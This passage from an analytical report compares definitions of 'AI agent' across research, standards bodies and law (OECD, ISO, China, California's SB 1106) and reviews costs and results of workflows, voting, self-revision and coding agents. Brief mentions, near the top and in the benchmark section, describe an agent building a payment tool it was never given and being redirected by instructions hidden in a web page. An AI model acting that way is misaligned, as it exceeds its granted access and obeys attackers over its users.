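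The ladder also ranks systems by how much control they have and leaves out the consequences. A multi-step agent with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a code-writing agent in a sealed sandbox. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a system free to write code might build a payment tool that nobody gave it. That is a good reason to worry about insecure sandboxes, but it makes the sandbox's security as important as the agent's level.

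### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) uses "AI agent" for a modular system that automates a narrow task. It uses "agentic AI" for several agents that divide a larger goal among themselves, keep persistent memory and coordinate their work.

An OECD expert group has adopted a similar contrast. According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents sense and affect their surroundings partly on their own, and use tools where a goal requires them. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents" that pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. The underlying working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, collects the features that existing definitions mention most often, so it is evidence of how people use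 the terms but only weak support for using them that way. Inria (2026), from the French computer science institute, also finds that definitions of agentic AI have multi-agent collaboration in common, but its agreement isn't independent because it cites both Sapkota and the OECD.

The contrast is attractive for policy because a regulator might well want a separate word for systems in which several agents pass work to one another. Agents in such systems can misinterpret one another's outputs, and it may be unclear which agent caused a mistake.

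"Agentic AI" is a poor name for multi-agent systems because other writers already use "agentic" differently. Shavit and colleagues apply it to any system with enough agent-like properties, including a single agent. Anthropic counts both agents and fixed workflows as "agentic systems", while the OECD describes agentic AI as made up of agents. The established term "multi-agent system" would avoid the confusion.

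A more serious problem with the bundle of properties is that the number of agents, the length of the work and the amount of supervision vary separately. One model might spend a day alone reorganising a contract archive, while three models with different role prompts might exchange drafts for two minutes under a fixed script. The single model has more of the independence and endurance that the OECD associates with agentic AI, and the group of three has only the multiple agents. The OECD's "generally" allows exceptions, which is fine in a description of usage, but in a statute it would leave a company unsure whether the definition covered its system.

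### Official and legal definitions

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 has one of the broadest definitions. Its 2022 text defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This is close to the definition in Russell and Norvig's textbook and arguably includes a thermostat. European standards bodies adopted the text in 2023, and SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of a version corrected in December 2025. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a second amendment that began in October 2025. A vocabulary standard imposes no duties by itself, but a contract that uses its definition of an agent covers the same broad range of systems.

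NIST, the US federal standards agency, describes agents in passing as "capable of autonomous actions" in its notice *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the resulting standards to influence procurement and financial supervision. If they do, suppliers will need to know whether an action is still autonomous when a person has approved it, which the notice's phrase leaves unclear.

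The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't define agents separately. It regulates "AI systems", which infer from their inputs how to produce outputs and operate with varying levels of autonomy. The obligations that apply to an agent therefore depend largely on its purpose, such as screening job applicants. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the EU AI Office calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". China had issued guidance specifically on autonomous agents by mid-2026, although Forkast states that no major jurisdiction had done so.

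In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies published a guideline that defines agents as intelligent systems with "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution capabilities", according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). Read as a minimum, this definition requires all five capabilities. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the guideline provides for mandatory standards, government filing and recall mechanisms in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and self-regulation in low-risk ones. A hospital supplier whose translation system forgets each document after finishing it would therefore have a reason to argue that the system lacks "memory" and falls outside these rules.

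Senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill SB 1106 came close to putting a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" into California statute. It would have added such systems to a state inventory of high-risk automated systems and to an analysis of threats to critical infrastructure. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, wrote that the bill would be the first US law, state or federal, to define the term. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, sets out four competing drafts.

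| Draft | How many agents | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as of June | One, or several together | Pursue multistep or abstract objectives, act through tools or accounts, and leave its own or the user's network or shell |
| CAIDP | Several, coordinated | Any one of three: work towards a goal with little human help, break down or delegate tasks, or carry out actions |
| Committee's suggestion | One or more | Break down tasks, adapt, and select, direct or carry out actions |
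| Author's replacement, July | One system is enough | Break down or delegate tasks, adjust to results without waiting for the user, and act in the world |

The June draft also applied only to "stochastic" AI, meaning AI with a random element in its output. CAIDP objected that this would exempt equally risky systems built differently and would require enforcers to establish how random a product is. It also objected that a system able to carry out tasks and use outside services would not be covered if it couldn't leave the network by itself. Both criticisms are sound, but CAIDP's own draft has a similar gap. It requires several coordinated agents, so it would exclude a single agent with full access to a company's accounts.

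The committee wanted a simple, broad definition based on what a system does, reasoning that legislators can narrow a broad term later more easily than widen a narrow one. It noted that California's definition of "artificial intelligence" had spread to 13 code sections in eighteen months. The July replacement is simpler than the June text but has problems of its own. An agent that always asks for consent might fall outside it, although "can" suggests that an agent would still be covered if the user could switch the consent setting off. The list of ways to act in the world ends with "operating outside its own", with the noun missing.

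SB 1106 did not become law. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, records that the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August. The bill lapsed when the legislative session ended on 31 August, the date given in the legal alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026).

### Where a rule can draw the line

Defenders of a scale can fairly say that any cutoff will separate some systems that are almost the same. If two translation agents differ only in that one keeps its notes for an hour and the other for a week, it is strange to call only one an agent. But a legislator still needs an answer, because a duty to register either applies or it doesn't. The best reply is to attach different duties to different points on the scale. A law could require activity logs from any system that acts without approval,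 and an outside audit only if the system can also spend money. This is more precise than a single label, but someone still has to choose where on the scale each duty begins.

A definition by minimum conditions gives the legislator a yes or no, provided that its terms are clear. Bent's first condition depends on the word "meaningfully", which is not defined. It also requires a change that an observer can detect, but this excludes very little, because almost any saved file is such a change. A draft on the translator's own disk is presumably not a meaningful change and a signed contract in the customer's inbox is one, but a corrected entry in the company's termbase could be judged either way.

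"Between interactions" is just as unclear. If an interaction is a single tool call, an agent that keeps a history during one run meets Bent's third condition, but if it is a whole session with a user, the agent needs storage that lasts after the run ends. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish agents that call tools ad hoc from newer systems with persistent workspaces, which keep files, logs and reusable procedures for later work. Under the stricter reading, many of the ad hoc systems would not count as agents.

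Bent accepts that the criteria are qualitative and leaves measurable standards to future research. Some may object that a stricter definition could stifle new ideas, but Bent replies that the word is now so broad that it hinders research, and that the graded dimensions preserve flexibility. Others may object that researchers and institutions resist new terminology, and Bent answers that the documented problems of ambiguity outweigh the trouble of changing it. Bent documents conflicting usage but doesn't estimate how much research or policy has gone wrong because of it. It may be enough for researchers to follow Bent's more modest advice and state which dimensions a study concerns and to what degree.

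Lawmakers can also deal with a vague term by listing exclusions. California's existing definition of an "automated decision system" covers systems that materially affect people, and "materially" is no clearer than "meaningfully", but the statute lists exclusions, including spam filters, calculators and databases. A definition of agents by minimum conditions could likewise list the systems it excludes.

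How vague a definition can be depends on the consequences of meeting it. Under SB 1106, wrongly including a translation tool would have added one entry to a state inventory. But a supplier that could face a product recall needs a condition it can check before selling the system, such as whether the system can send a document to a patient without a person's approval.

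## The definitions tested on borderline systems

Even a vague definition may classify most real systems clearly. The table below applies four tests from the preceding sections to seven systems: whether the model chooses the next step (Anthropic and LangChain), whether it runs tools in a loop (Willison), whether the system meets Bent's three conditions (environmental effect, goal-directed behaviour and lasting state), and whether the system works independently for a user (OpenAI).

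Web search is the chatbot's only tool. The fixed chain drafts a translation, evaluates it and refines it without tools. The coding agent edits files and runs a project's tests without asking for approval. "Disputed" means the wording allows both answers or published sources disagree.

| System | Model chooses the next step | Tools in a loop | Bent's three conditions | Independent work for a user |
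|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Disputed: it runs unattended but contains no AI |
| One-prompt translation | No | No | No | No |
| Reasoning model without tools | Disputed: it orders its own reasoning, but the program has one step | No | No | Disputed: it may work for minutes unaided, but OpenAI excludes single-turn models |
| Chatbot that may search the web | Yes | Disputed: yes if it can search again after reading the results | No | Disputed: it works out an answer alone but takes no action for the user |
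| Fixed translate–evaluate–refine chain | No | No | No | Disputed: it runs unattended, but a programmer chose every step |
| Orchestrator with workers | Disputed: the model chooses the subtasks, but code may fix the stages | Disputed: yes if it can call workers again after seeing results | Disputed: it depends on the workers' tools and on what outlasts the run | Yes |
| Coding agent that runs tests | Yes | Yes | Disputed: yes if state kept during one run is enough | Yes |

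The four tests agree only on the one-prompt translation, and at least one published paper calls even that an agent.

Under a test that isn't in the table, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. If someone alters what the heater does, an existing thermostat goes on switching as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat a program trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because its behaviour is frozen after training. A language model's parameters are frozen too, but a coding agent that sees a command fail can try another one, so it would probably pass the test.

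Reasoning models are harder to classify. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of systems available in 2024, gives OpenAI's o1-preview as its example of a "universal" agent. It also makes an exception to list o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, before its release. It excludes systems with no more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web. A model that mainly reasons at length could therefore rank above a chatbot that uses a tool. This ranking fits the index's criteria, which include long-term planning, but Willison's definition reverses it. Control flow is a clearer criterion here, because no software acts between one line of reasoning and the next.

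*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that catalogue, separates chatbots with web search from browser agents because the chatbots mainly retrieve and summarise. But a chatbot's classification can change when its developer adds a feature. Dias Ferreira scores a stateless chatbot and a chat assistant with memory and tools identically on every element except the appraisal of what matters in a situation. The assistant draws on what it remembers and considers the effects of a tool call before making it, which is enough for Dias Ferreira to count it as a minimal agent, although it still answers only when prompted. Bent likewise treats models with tool access as an edge case that depends heavily on the implementation. A product name such as "ChatGPT" is therefore not enough to classify a system, and a writer has to specify which features were on.

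Anthropic has changed its label for the orchestrator. In 2024 it classed the orchestrator as a workflow, along with a loop in which one model call evaluates another's output, as in literary translation. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) presents very similar arrangements as multi-agent patterns and calls the generator-verifier loop the simplest. Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, which Willison quotes, defined a multi-agent system as several models that each use tools in a loop. By that definition, the newer label fits when the verifier can run tests or search a knowledge base, but fits badly when two prompts only exchange text.

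### One prompt, three prompts and the word "agent"

*Are AI agents the new machine translation frontier?* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) defines agents as autonomous or semi-autonomous programs that reason about tasks and act towards predefined goals. It contrasts them with traditional translation systems, which it describes as static pipelines from source text to target text. But its examples of a "single-agent workflow" include both a language model with a simple translation prompt and a call to a traditional neural translation system, which is the kind of static pipeline it contrasts with agents.

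Briva-Iglesias built a pilot "multi-agent" system for translating legal texts, with four roles: translator, adequacy reviewer, fluency reviewer and editor. The roles could have had access to legal databases, but in the pilot they used only the language model. The pilot therefore lacks tool use, which Briva-Iglesias lists as one of four core attributes on which the usefulness of translation agents depends. Briva-Iglesias also describes five possible "multi-agent workflows" and credits them to a 2024 post in which Anthropic classifies the same five patterns as workflows rather than agents.

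Iguenfer and Chtouki (2026), in *Large Language Models or AI Agents for English to Arabic Translation?*, use the labels differently. Their "LLM" is GPT-5-mini with one detailed prompt, which includes five sample translations. Their "AI agent" is the same model with three prompts in a fixed order:

1. The model translates a Wikipedia excerpt with the prompt from the "LLM" condition.
2. It scores its translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy, fluency and style, and lists up to three improvements.
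3. It rewrites the translation to make those improvements.

Iguenfer and Chtouki define an agent as a system that carries out tasks autonomously by devising workflows with its available tools. Their system has no tools, and they devised the workflow themselves. Under the control-flow definition, neither of their systems is an agent, nor is Briva-Iglesias's single prompt.

Sources disagree just as much about how many agents a system contains. Briva-Iglesias counts three agents in an earlier system by Andrew Ng, in which one step translates, another suggests improvements and a last step produces the final text. Iguenfer and Chtouki call a system with almost the same three steps a single agent, though it contains none under the control-flow definition.

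| Arrangement | Briva-Iglesias | Iguenfer and Chtouki | Control-flow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation prompt | One agent | An LLM, not an agent | No agent |
| Translate, criticise, refine | Three agents | One agent | No agent |

Both papers describe openly what they built, so anyone who reads the methods can find out. But titles, abstracts and literature reviews reach more readers. Iguenfer and Chtouki's abstract attributes the gain in their BLEU score to "methods involving autonomous reasoning". A more accurate abstract would attribute it to two extra calls in an order that the researchers fixed.

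### Comparisons, counts and benchmarks

Inconsistent labels make it hard to combine results. Suppose a reviewer collects every study that compares "agents" with "LLMs" on translation. A single prompt counts as an LLM under Iguenfer and Chtouki's labels and as an agent under Briva-Iglesias's. The two papers also vary different things. Iguenfer and Chtouki keep the model and the opening prompt constant and add self-criticism, so their comparison is evidence about self-criticism, not about whether translation improves when a model can choose its own steps or consult a termbase, as readers are likely to expect of an "agent".

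Counts of deployed agents depend on the rules for inclusion. Casper and colleagues listed 67 systems for 2024, and Staufer and colleagues listed 30 for 2025, out of 95 candidates. Agents hadn't become rarer. Staufer and colleagues deliberately covered fewer systems in greater depth, with stricter conditions:

- the system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions;
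- it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools;
- it can do most of a task independently and adapt to related tasks;
- it attracts substantial public interest or comes from a large or otherwise significant developer;
- it is publicly available, works with little set-up and handles general-purpose tasks.

The general-purpose requirement excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, even if they choose their own steps and run tests. Claude Code is included because people can use it for other work. Of the 30 entries, 13 are business platforms that typically let customers build workflows with agentic actions inside individual steps. Under the control-flow definition, some of these would be fixed workflows that contain agents. The figure of 30 is therefore a count of prominent general-purpose products, not the number of agents in use.

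*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) uses looser criteria. The 22 "agentic" systems it analyses are public, interactive and multi-step, and they call tools or execute actions. None of these criteria requires the model to choose a step, so an interactive translation program that always looks up a termbase before drafting could qualify. The website AIAgentsList.com, which Staufer and colleagues mention, is broader still and lists more than 600 "agentic" products.

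The rules also affect what a regulator can learn from such figures. Casper and colleagues found a published safety policy for 13 of their 67 systems, and 18 of the 67 came from academic projects. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries in their catalogue. Both results show poor disclosure, but a regulator can't compare them to tell whether it improved during 2025, because the two teams counted different things about different kinds of system.

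Benchmarks have a similar problem. Bent points out that several test suites for agents measure supposed components of agency without fully defining an agent. Dias Ferreira's survey of current suites shows how much the measured properties differ:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Completion of 108 long computer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours |
| τ²-bench | Tool use under explicit policies, including whether the system follows them |
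| Vending-Bench 2 | Coherence over thousands of steps in a year-long task |
| AgentDojo | Whether planted instructions can redirect the system |
| ProAgentBench | Whether the system judges correctly when to offer help |

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An agent that finishes long computer tasks may also obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, so "scores well on agent benchmarks" is not very informative unless the writer names the benchmark. Dias Ferreira adds that most suites begin with a task already assigned. They therefore can't test whether a contract-monitoring system correctly avoids alerting a lawyer to a trivial edit, such as a moved comma. This limitation matters to a buyer who wants a system that acts unprompted, though it would be unfair to call it a defect in a benchmark for software repair.

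### Facts to report under any definition

A writer can avoid most of these problems by reporting four facts alongside the label: what sets the order of steps, which tools can change something, what persists, and what stops the run. Here are those facts for Iguenfer and Chtouki's system and for the three-tool contract agent from the section on control flow.

| Fact | Iguenfer and Chtouki's "AI agent" | Contract agent with a termbase |
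|---|---|---|
| Who sets the order of steps | The researchers, in advance | The model, during the run |
| Tools that can change something | None | One, which saves a draft |
| What persists | The draft and the critique pass to the last prompt | The full history during the run, and the saved draft afterwards |
| What stops the run | The fixed sequence ends | The model replies without a tool call, or the run reaches twenty turns |

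Where code and model share control, a writer should say who sets the order in each part of the system.

A list of an agent's tools should also describe the risk of each one. OpenAI advises developers to rate that risk by whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Saving a draft and emailing a signed contract both require a tool that can write, but only the email may be irreversible.

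Persistence has to cover what each step receives as well as what the system stores afterwards. The refinement prompt that Iguenfer and Chtouki print contains the Arabic draft and the critique but not the English original, which a reader couldn't tell from the term "AI agent". If a system of this design mistranslated the indemnity clause and made the Supplier's duty optional, the last step could restore the duty only if the critique had mentioned the mistake.

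Staufer and colleagues show that much of this information is available for commercial products. Their catalogue has 45 fields per system, including tools, memory, approval requirements and emergency stops. They filled it in from public sources and correspondence with developers, without choosing a definition of "agent". They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, mostly in the categories for safety and for interaction with other systems. A writer should report such gaps as unknown, since a missing description of an emergency stop doesn't prove that the product lacks one.

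The stopping rule is easy to overlook when every demonstration ends well. Anthropic warns that a generator and a verifier can go back and forth without converging, and recommends limiting the number of rounds and setting a fallback, such as passing the task to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats. If a reviewer model keeps rejecting a translator model's Spanish for "loss", a limit of three rounds stops the exchange. The customer also needs to know whether the system then delivers the last draft with a warning or presents it as approved.

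## What a workflow adds to a single prompt, and what it costs

A fixed workflow or an agent costs more than a single prompt because it calls the model repeatedly, so it is worth using only if the extra calls improve the result. They can help by adding computation, bringing in new information, giving each call a narrower job, or producing several attempts to choose from. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, provides some of these benefits in one call.

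| Source of gain | Fixed workflow | Agent | One call to a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | A set number of extra calls | As many turns as the model uses, up to a limit | Yes, as longer reasoning |
| New information | Whatever the code looks up | Whatever the model decides to look up | Only what the prompt already contains |
| Narrower instructions | A separate prompt for each step | Seldom, since one history usually holds everything | Partly: it can work in stages, but with the whole prompt in view |
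| Selection among attempts | Code can vote on answers or test them | The model can test an attempt and try again | Partly: it can compare drafts but can't run a test on them |

Even models without special training in long reasoning revise some of their work within a single answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the written reasoning of several models and found that the models often corrected them later in the same answer. A separate "check your work" call may therefore repeat checks the first call already made.

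Reasoning cannot supply information the model doesn't have, such as a company termbase's requirement that "late delivery" be translated as "entrega tardía". A programmer can search the termbase first and put the results into the prompt, and Anthropic advises that single calls with retrieved material and examples are usually enough for many applications. This works only when someone knows beforehand what the model will need, so it fails if the need appears partway through, for example after a test produces an error message.

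*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of narrower inputs in a fixed workflow for software repair. The workflow was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems ("issues") that users had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one step, the model picks out the functions and classes that may need changing. When the model was given only a list of their headers, its selection included every place the developers had edited for 58.3% of issues, at $0.02 per issue. With the complete files, the figures were 53.7% and $0.15. The model was GPT-4o from May 2024. Newer models may lose less accuracy on long inputs, but they still have to process all the text.

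### Chains and votes

If each step in a twenty-step workflow succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole workflow succeeds 67% of the time. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose every step succeeds on half of a company's contracts, and each step succeeds 96% of the time on the other, harder half. The average success rate per step is still 98%, but the share of flawless runs rises to (1 + 0.96^20)/2, or 72%, because all the failures fall on the harder contracts.

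Repair can help much more. If a check finds and fixes half of the wrong steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole run 82% of the time. But a check can also spoil a correct step. If it does this just 1% of the time, the reliability of each step is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.9802

and the run is back at 67%. Since most steps are right to begin with, a small rate of false alarms cancels a high rate of repair.

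For several attempts at one question, the simplest way to choose is a majority vote. With three independent attempts, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

Voting helps less when failures cluster. If the model always fails on the same 20% of questions, all three attempts fail together and the vote's accuracy stays at 80%. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured voting with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. The middle column below gives the independence formula's result for the paper's starting accuracy.

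| Attempts | Majority right if errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 96.3% | 88.2% |

Voting still helps a good deal, but nine attempts yield little more than half of the gain that independence would predict.

Voting also works only when separate answers can match each other. Agentless strips comments and spacing from its candidate patches (proposed code changes) before counting them, then submits the most frequent one. Two good Spanish translations of the indemnity clause will rarely match word for word, so translations can be put to a vote only on a narrower question, such as whether the verb should express a duty or an option.

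Testing answers can work better than voting on them. A perfect test finds the right answer whenever at least one attempt is right. With three independent attempts, each right 80% of the time, that happens 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, of the time. Tests written by a model are much less reliable. Agentless produced tests that reproduced the reported problem for 213 of the 300 issues, but the developers' own fixes passed only 94 of these tests. Xia and colleagues therefore also run the project's existing tests, and rely on those alone if no patch passes the new test.

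### What a loop reads

An agent's harness usually sends the whole history to the model again at every turn. Let c be the number of tokens in the instructions and task, and a the number that each turn adds. Turn k then reads c + (k − 1)a tokens, and n turns together read

nc + an(n − 1)/2

With c = 2,000, a = 500 and n = 20, the total is 40,000 + 95,000 = 135,000 input tokens, although the history never exceeds 11,500 tokens. Doubling the turns to 40 would raise the total to 470,000, about 3.5 times as many.

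*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of a plain model as αN, where N is the number of tokens it generates and α is the cost of each, and adds terms for an agent's tools, memory and retries. Those terms leave out the repeated reading, though the survey explains that each step's output becomes input for the next. Under the formula given earlier, an agent's consumption grows quadratically, not "exponentially" as the survey says. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) includes an example in which growth is between linear and quadratic. SWE-agent, a program for repairing software, used 35 calls and 440,000 tokens with one model, and 181 calls and 8.1 million tokens with another, so calls rose about fivefold and tokens eighteenfold. The longer runs also succeeded less often, 10% of the time against 28%.

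A fixed workflow can avoid this growth by passing each call only the information it needs. *PatchPilot* (2025) likewise attributes the high cost of most bug-searching agents to the history they carry along.

Prompt caching reduces the difference. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate cost as

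C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

where I is all input tokens, R those read from the cache, W those written to it and O the output, each with its own price p. In the twenty-turn example, only 11,500 input tokens are new and 123,500 are repeats. If a cached token costs a tenth of a new one and writing to the cache costs nothing extra, the input costs as much as 23,850 new tokens, or 18% of the uncached price. The saving depends on an unchanged history, so a harness that rewrites old turns as a summary loses much of it.

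Caching also makes published costs unreliable. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one run from its token logs and got $41.76, compared with a published cost of $489.29. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), OpenHands used the most tokens but was not the most expensive agent, because of caching.

### Andrew Ng's comparison

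The best-known figures in favour of agentic workflows come from Andrew Ng's newsletter, The Batch (2024), which in March 2024 compared results on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. Ng concluded that the loop improved results far more than the newer model did, and predicted that agentic workflows might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models.

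Ng's team collected these figures from several research groups, not from one controlled experiment, and "up to" refers to the best result among them. The figures also don't separate the sources of improvement. A loop that runs the code gets new information, one that writes ten versions benefits from selecting among them, and one that only rereads its draft adds computation. The letter doesn't include costs either, so readers can't tell whether a single prompt to GPT-4 was better value.

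Two months later, OpenAI reported about 90% on HumanEval for GPT-4o with a single prompt, which left loops little room to improve the score. As *AgentForge* (2026) points out, HumanEval also tests only single functions, without the surrounding project. Researchers have since moved to tasks like those in SWE-bench, where a system first has to find the code that needs changing. Ng's prediction held up better there, since loops became the usual approach to repository work, while better models made them largely unnecessary for single functions.

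### Revision with and without outside feedback

A week after publishing those figures, The Batch recommended "reflection", in which a model examines and improves its own work, as quick to implement and surprisingly effective. Huang and colleagues had already tested this in 2023 by having models answer a question, review the answer, and use the review to answer again. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answers, it fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4, tested on 200 of the problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The correct answers didn't tell the model how to fix its mistakes, but they prevented it from replacing an answer that was already right.

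A weak first prompt can also make revision look better than it is. In an earlier study of a writing task with required content, seven calls raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues put the missing instructions into the first prompt and got 81.8 with one call. Revising that output lowered the score to 75.1.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The tests covered maths, reading comprehension and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The change in accuracy depends on three numbers:

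change = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

A is the accuracy before revision, recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and harm is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4%. On the reading task, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at 89%.

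Revision improves accuracy only while A is below recovery/(recovery + harm), which is about 65% for the smaller model's rates and 87% for the larger model's. An automatic second pass is therefore riskier for a strong translator model that gets most clauses right than for a weak one. An accuracy of 17.4% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, so part of its gain may come from a poor first attempt, as in the writing task. Still, revision helped in slightly more than half of the combinations, so the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now too sweeping. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of revision without outside feedback may vary by task.

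Outside feedback can help a model correct its work, but the feedback can be wrong. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains one model to write tests and another to repair code using the results. Together they reach 72.6%, 4.3 points above the same repair model without tests. Before that training, generated tests could improve or degrade the same repair model's performance, depending on which model wrote them.

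### Fixed pipelines and agents in software repair

Software repair has the most direct comparisons of fixed workflows with agents, because hidden tests can be used to check whether a patch works. Agentless is a fixed workflow that locates the code to change, generates 40 patches and then selects one. Xia and colleagues compared its results with those published for other systems on the same 300 issues. Some of the published results are below.

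| System | Type | Model | Solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files and one prompt | Single call | Claude 3 Opus | 4.3% | $0.25 |
| Agentless | Fixed workflow | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| Moatless | Agent | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| OpenDevin (now OpenHands) | Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| SWE-agent | Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |

Agentless beat every open-source agent in the comparison, though some closed commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%. The single prompt scored very low, but it ran on an older model, so the difference can't all be attributed to the workflow. Although Moatless is an agent, it cost only a fifth as much as Agentless.

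These prices have since been repeated with the wrong model labels. *IssueExec* (2026) lists $0.70 for Agentless, $1.14 for OpenHands and $1.62 for SWE-agent, and attributes all three to GPT-4o. The figures match the 2024 ones to the cent, but two of those were for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these are probably not new measurements.

Agents now get the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which GPT-4o solved 38.8% of the issues with Agentless and 23.2% with SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple loop in which the model writes shell commands and reads their output. The survey lists no Agentless result for Claude Opus 4.7, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the model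 and how much from the way it was set up.

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small open-weight models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks the four agents and Agentless solved, with tokens per solved task in brackets. The sixth harness, AutoCodeRover, mixes fixed phases with searches that the model directs.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
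|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 (15.6 million) | 42 (5.1 million) | 54 (4.3 million) |
| OpenCode | 61 (26.3 million) | 51 (6.9 million) | 44 (6.9 million) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 (9.5 million) | 49 (6.2 million) | 22 (9.9 million) |
| SWE-agent | 22 (87.8 million) | 51 (11.0 million) | 31 (6.7 million) |
| Agentless (reduced) | 39 (0.1 million) | 23 (0.2 million) | 17 (0.2 million) |

For every model, the best agent solved at least 24 more tasks than the fixed pipeline but used far more tokens. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands solved 24 more tasks, at about 41 million tokens per additional task. A bad pairing of agent and model can do worse than the pipeline on both measures. With the same model, SWE-agent solved 17 fewer tasks than the pipeline and used several hundred times as many tokens per solved task.

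The comparison puts the pipeline at a disadvantage because Zhao and colleagues reduced Agentless to a single patch with no testing, which removes its selection step. Restoring that step wouldn't make token use high, since the full 2024 version averaged about 78,000 tokens per issue, or roughly 240,000 per solved issue. It is unknown how many more tasks the full version would solve with these models. Zhao and colleagues also kept only one attempt per task, and the harnesses had different time and step limits, so small differences between the scores mean little.

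*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that the agents' lead comes from their ability to run tests. The study gave three coding agents 200 issues with and without permission to run the project's code, and let them read and edit files either way. The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved on average only 1.25 percentage points more of the issues when they could run code. Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens when it could not. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed patches had passed the tests the agents chose themselves, so those tests often missed the remaining fault.

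If running code adds so little, much of the agents' advantage may come from choosing which files to read and when to stop looking, though Lin and colleagues did not test this directly. Their samples of 100 issues were too small to rule out a modest benefit from running code in most comparisons. The models might have remembered the fixes from training, so the researchers added an agent whose model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. That check is weak because SWE-bench Verified was drawn from an older benchmark of public issues, which the model could already have seen.

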